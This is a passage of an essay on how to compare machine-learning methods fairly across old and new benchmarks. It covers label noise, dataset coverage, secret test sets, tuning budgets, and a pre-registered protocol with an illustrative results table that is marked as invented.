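so every difference between models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*. With 10% wrong labels, a lead of one point appears as 0.8 points. The models still disagree on 10% of the examples, so detecting the lead takes about 12,300 examples instead of 7,800.

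New datasets are especially likely to contain undiscovered faults, because few people have worked with them. In one application that Hu and colleagues studied, 50 of 125 data files contained two columns with the same name. A method called CIRCA failed on 49 of them without an error message and returned the columns in file order as its answer. Removing the duplicate columns raised its accuracy on this application from 43% to 67%.

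### Which examples a ranking describes

The makers of a dataset always leave something out, and a ranking applies only to what they kept. For seven of ten widely used benchmarks, Li could compare the released data with their source, and found that the makers had excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the possible test material. If they excluded a share *W* of the test cases, one method's lead over another in the whole population is

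(1 − *W*) × (lead on the cases kept) + *W* × (lead on the cases excluded)

Suppose the new method leads by one point on a dataset that covers 40% of the population. The old method is better overall if it leads by more than 0.67 points on the other 60%.

Li tested how much this matters on WN18RR, a benchmark in which methods predict missing links between word meanings. WN18RR covers 41,105 of the 112,199 relevant meanings in its source, the dictionary WordNet. Li trained several methods on the wider WordNet network and gave them the same queries twice, first with only WN18RR's meanings as possible answers and then with all 112,199.

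Restricting the data to the benchmark's meanings changed the order of only one of 15 pairs of methods. DistMult was slightly better than ConvE on those meanings and slightly worse on the full set, by a score that measures how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one. The order did not change under a second score, or when Li gave rare meanings less weight. Li could run this test on only one of the ten benchmarks.

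If the makers of a new benchmark remove easy questions by a vote of existing models, the benchmark is also biased against those models. A model's right answers help to remove questions and its wrong answers help to keep them, so voting can lower its score but never raise it. Li simulated such votes with stored answers to the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. Voting in a panel of eight lowered a model's score by about 4.1 points, and voting in a panel of 96 lowered it by 0.4 points. Models released later did not vote, so the benchmark favours them over the older models that did.

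Some new datasets have no practical use. In AddNIST, for example, a program must add three handwritten digits stored in different colour channels. A high score shows that a method can cope with an unfamiliar structure, but this is little help to someone choosing a method for X-rays. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore recommend that researchers first state the conclusion they intend to draw, then list the conditions under which the scores would support it, gather evidence on those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to fit that evidence.

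### How novelty wears off, and what secrecy costs

A public dataset does not stay new for long. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that developers can train on the test data. Developers can also build their next methods on the first published results.

Keeping the test tasks secret slows this process but does not stop it. Cioppa and colleagues recount that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. For that many scores on 100 tasks, the bound for methods fixed in advance allows an error of about 25 points, and the error could be larger because some of these methods were not fixed in advance. A withheld dataset becomes a validation set once developers use its scores to guide their work, even if they never see the tasks.

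Organisers therefore have to replace withheld data regularly. Cioppa and colleagues suggest that after a private set has served its purpose, it should be used for a contest and later released with its labels for training. This works only as long as someone pays for new data.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for wrong labels, judging whether the examples suit their own purpose, or repeating the test with a corrected program. Because the files were public, Hu and colleagues could find the duplicate columns and discover that the benchmark's program read a different data file from the one its documentation described. Changing which file it read reversed the ranking of two methods on two applications.

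Cioppa and colleagues favour a compromise they call a sealed exam, following a proposal by Cruz and Aji. Developers hand in finished systems, an independent party runs them on secret tasks, and the organisers then publish the tasks and the scoring code. Anyone can check the result, but the next exam needs new tasks.

### Tuning on an unfamiliar dataset

Running every method with its published default settings can make a comparison unfair. The inventors chose those defaults on old benchmarks, so one method's defaults may suit the new task while another's do not. Untuned settings probably explain much of ConvNeXt's poor performance on AddNIST, for example.

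Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured this effect for programs that learn to control robots or play games from recorded behaviour. They tuned ten algorithms across 114 datasets. On the 49 datasets where they also ran the original programs with recommended settings, the algorithm BCQ did better than IQL with those settings, but IQL did better after tuning on each dataset.

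If researchers tune the methods, they have to decide what counts as an equal tuning budget. Giving every method the same number of tries favours those with few settings. Suppose a method works well only if each of its settings falls in the correct third of its range. A random try then has a 1/9 chance of success for a method with two settings and a 1/243 chance for a method with five. In 16 tries, the most that the geospatial benchmark *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) allows per dataset, the first method has an 85% chance of succeeding at least once and the second has a 6% chance.

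Giving every method the same computing time favours those that train quickly. If one method trains in a minute and another in ten, an hour allows 60 tries for the first and 6 for the second. The length of the time limit also matters. Zhang and Zhao describe FLAML, a program that chooses and tunes models automatically, as strong within seconds because it first tries settings that need little computing time. AutoGluon, which combines many models, generally does better when it has hours.

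Researchers also have to enforce the time limit. Zhang and Zhao compared their own program, Orcetra, with FLAML and AutoGluon on 513 datasets under a nominal limit of 60 seconds, and Orcetra won on 57.1% of them. They later found that Orcetra had used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, because it checked the time only between models. It had also chosen its best model by test score. When they corrected both faults on part of the collection, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing by test score accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and extra computing time for most of the rest. Using hundreds of datasets had not corrected these faults and had made the wrong result look more certain.

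Every tuning budget favors some methods over others, so the choice of budget should depend on the question being asked. Giving each method the same amount of time suits a user who needs a result quickly. Someone who wants to know how well each method can perform should tune both until further tries no longer improve either one.

### A protocol for one old and one new method

Suppose a team wants to know whether long-used benchmarks misrepresent how method B, from 2026, compares with method A, from 2015. It could proceed as follows:

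1. Write down the conclusion that the comparison should support, such as "B is better than A for sorting medical images with a few thousand training examples", and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Fix the code of both methods and the range of every setting that the search may change. Ask the inventors of both methods to check these choices.
3. Choose several old and several new datasets by a written rule before running either method on the new ones. Match the two groups in size, number of classes and source as closely as possible.
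4. Set a limit on tries or computing time, and have a separate program enforce it.
5. Fix the score, the treatment of failed runs and the statistical tests. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends also committing in advance to the number of test examples, the expected disagreement, the significance level and the power.
6. Tune both methods on every dataset, old and new, with only the training and validation data.
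7. Train each chosen setting five times with different random seeds, as *GEO-Bench-2* requires, and score every resulting model on the test set once. This matters because the earlier calculations of test size apply to two trained models, while the question is about methods.
8. Report the result on every dataset, along with the ranges searched, the number of tries and the score used to choose settings, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises. Publish each model's answer to each example. Hu and colleagues could inspect the published materials of 21 papers in their field, and none contained enough to recompute all the main comparisons without running the methods again.

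Step 6 includes the old datasets because published scores on them reflect unequal amounts of tuning. Equal tuning can change the ranking even on familiar data, as the reruns of language and image models showed. The team can also run A with its published settings on the old datasets. The difference between that score and A's retuned score estimates how much A benefits from settings that the community found over the years, though retuning cannot remove choices built into A's design.

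### What the results would and would not imply

The comparison measures how B's lead over A changes from old to new data. Suppose the team uses ten old and ten new datasets, and B's lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each average lead has a standard error of 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 points. The change between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.63² + 0.63²) ≈ 0.89 points, so its 95% interval extends roughly 1.8 points either way.

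The numbers in this table are invented. A positive lead means that B is better.

| B's lead on old data | B's lead on new data | Change, with 95% interval | What it would suggest | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | 0 (−1.8 to 1.8) | B is better on both kinds of data | that the old benchmarks cause no distortion at all |
| 0 | +3 | +3 (1.2 to 4.8) | the old benchmarks understate B | that A overfitted to their test sets |
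| +3 | 0 | −3 (−4.8 to −1.2) | B's lead depends on the old kind of data | that B's progress was not real |
| −1 | +1 | +2 (0.2 to 3.8) | the lead depends on the data | that B is better on new data |
| 0 | +1 | +1 (−0.8 to 2.8) | nothing definite | that old and new data agree |

We would expect the second row if years of work on the old benchmarks had inflated A's scores on them. But the new datasets may also suit B better, for example because they contain larger images. If image size is the reason, B's lead should also grow with image size within each group. A fresh test set for the old benchmarks would help separate the remaining explanations. If B also outperforms A on new examples of the old tasks, adaptive overfitting by A is a likely cause. If the two methods perform equally well on those examples, A's design probably suits that kind of data.

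In the third row, B's lead may have disappeared because the new datasets are too easy. Suppose A scores 90% and B scores 93% on the old data, and they score 98% and 98.6% on the new data. The lead falls from 3 points to 0.6, but B makes 30% fewer errors than A in both cases. The team should decide in advance whether to measure the lead in points or as a share of errors, and publish the scores so that readers can calculate both.

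In the fourth row, each average lead is uncertain by at least 1.2 points, so neither lead is enough to tell which method is better on that kind of data, even though the ranking appears to reverse. The change from one lead to the other is somewhat clearer.

The change in the last row is the hardest to detect. Comparing two leads takes far more data than establishing one, because both are uncertain. To detect a true change of one point with 80% power, the team would need about 63 datasets of each kind. With ten of each, it can expect to detect only changes of about 2.5 points or more.
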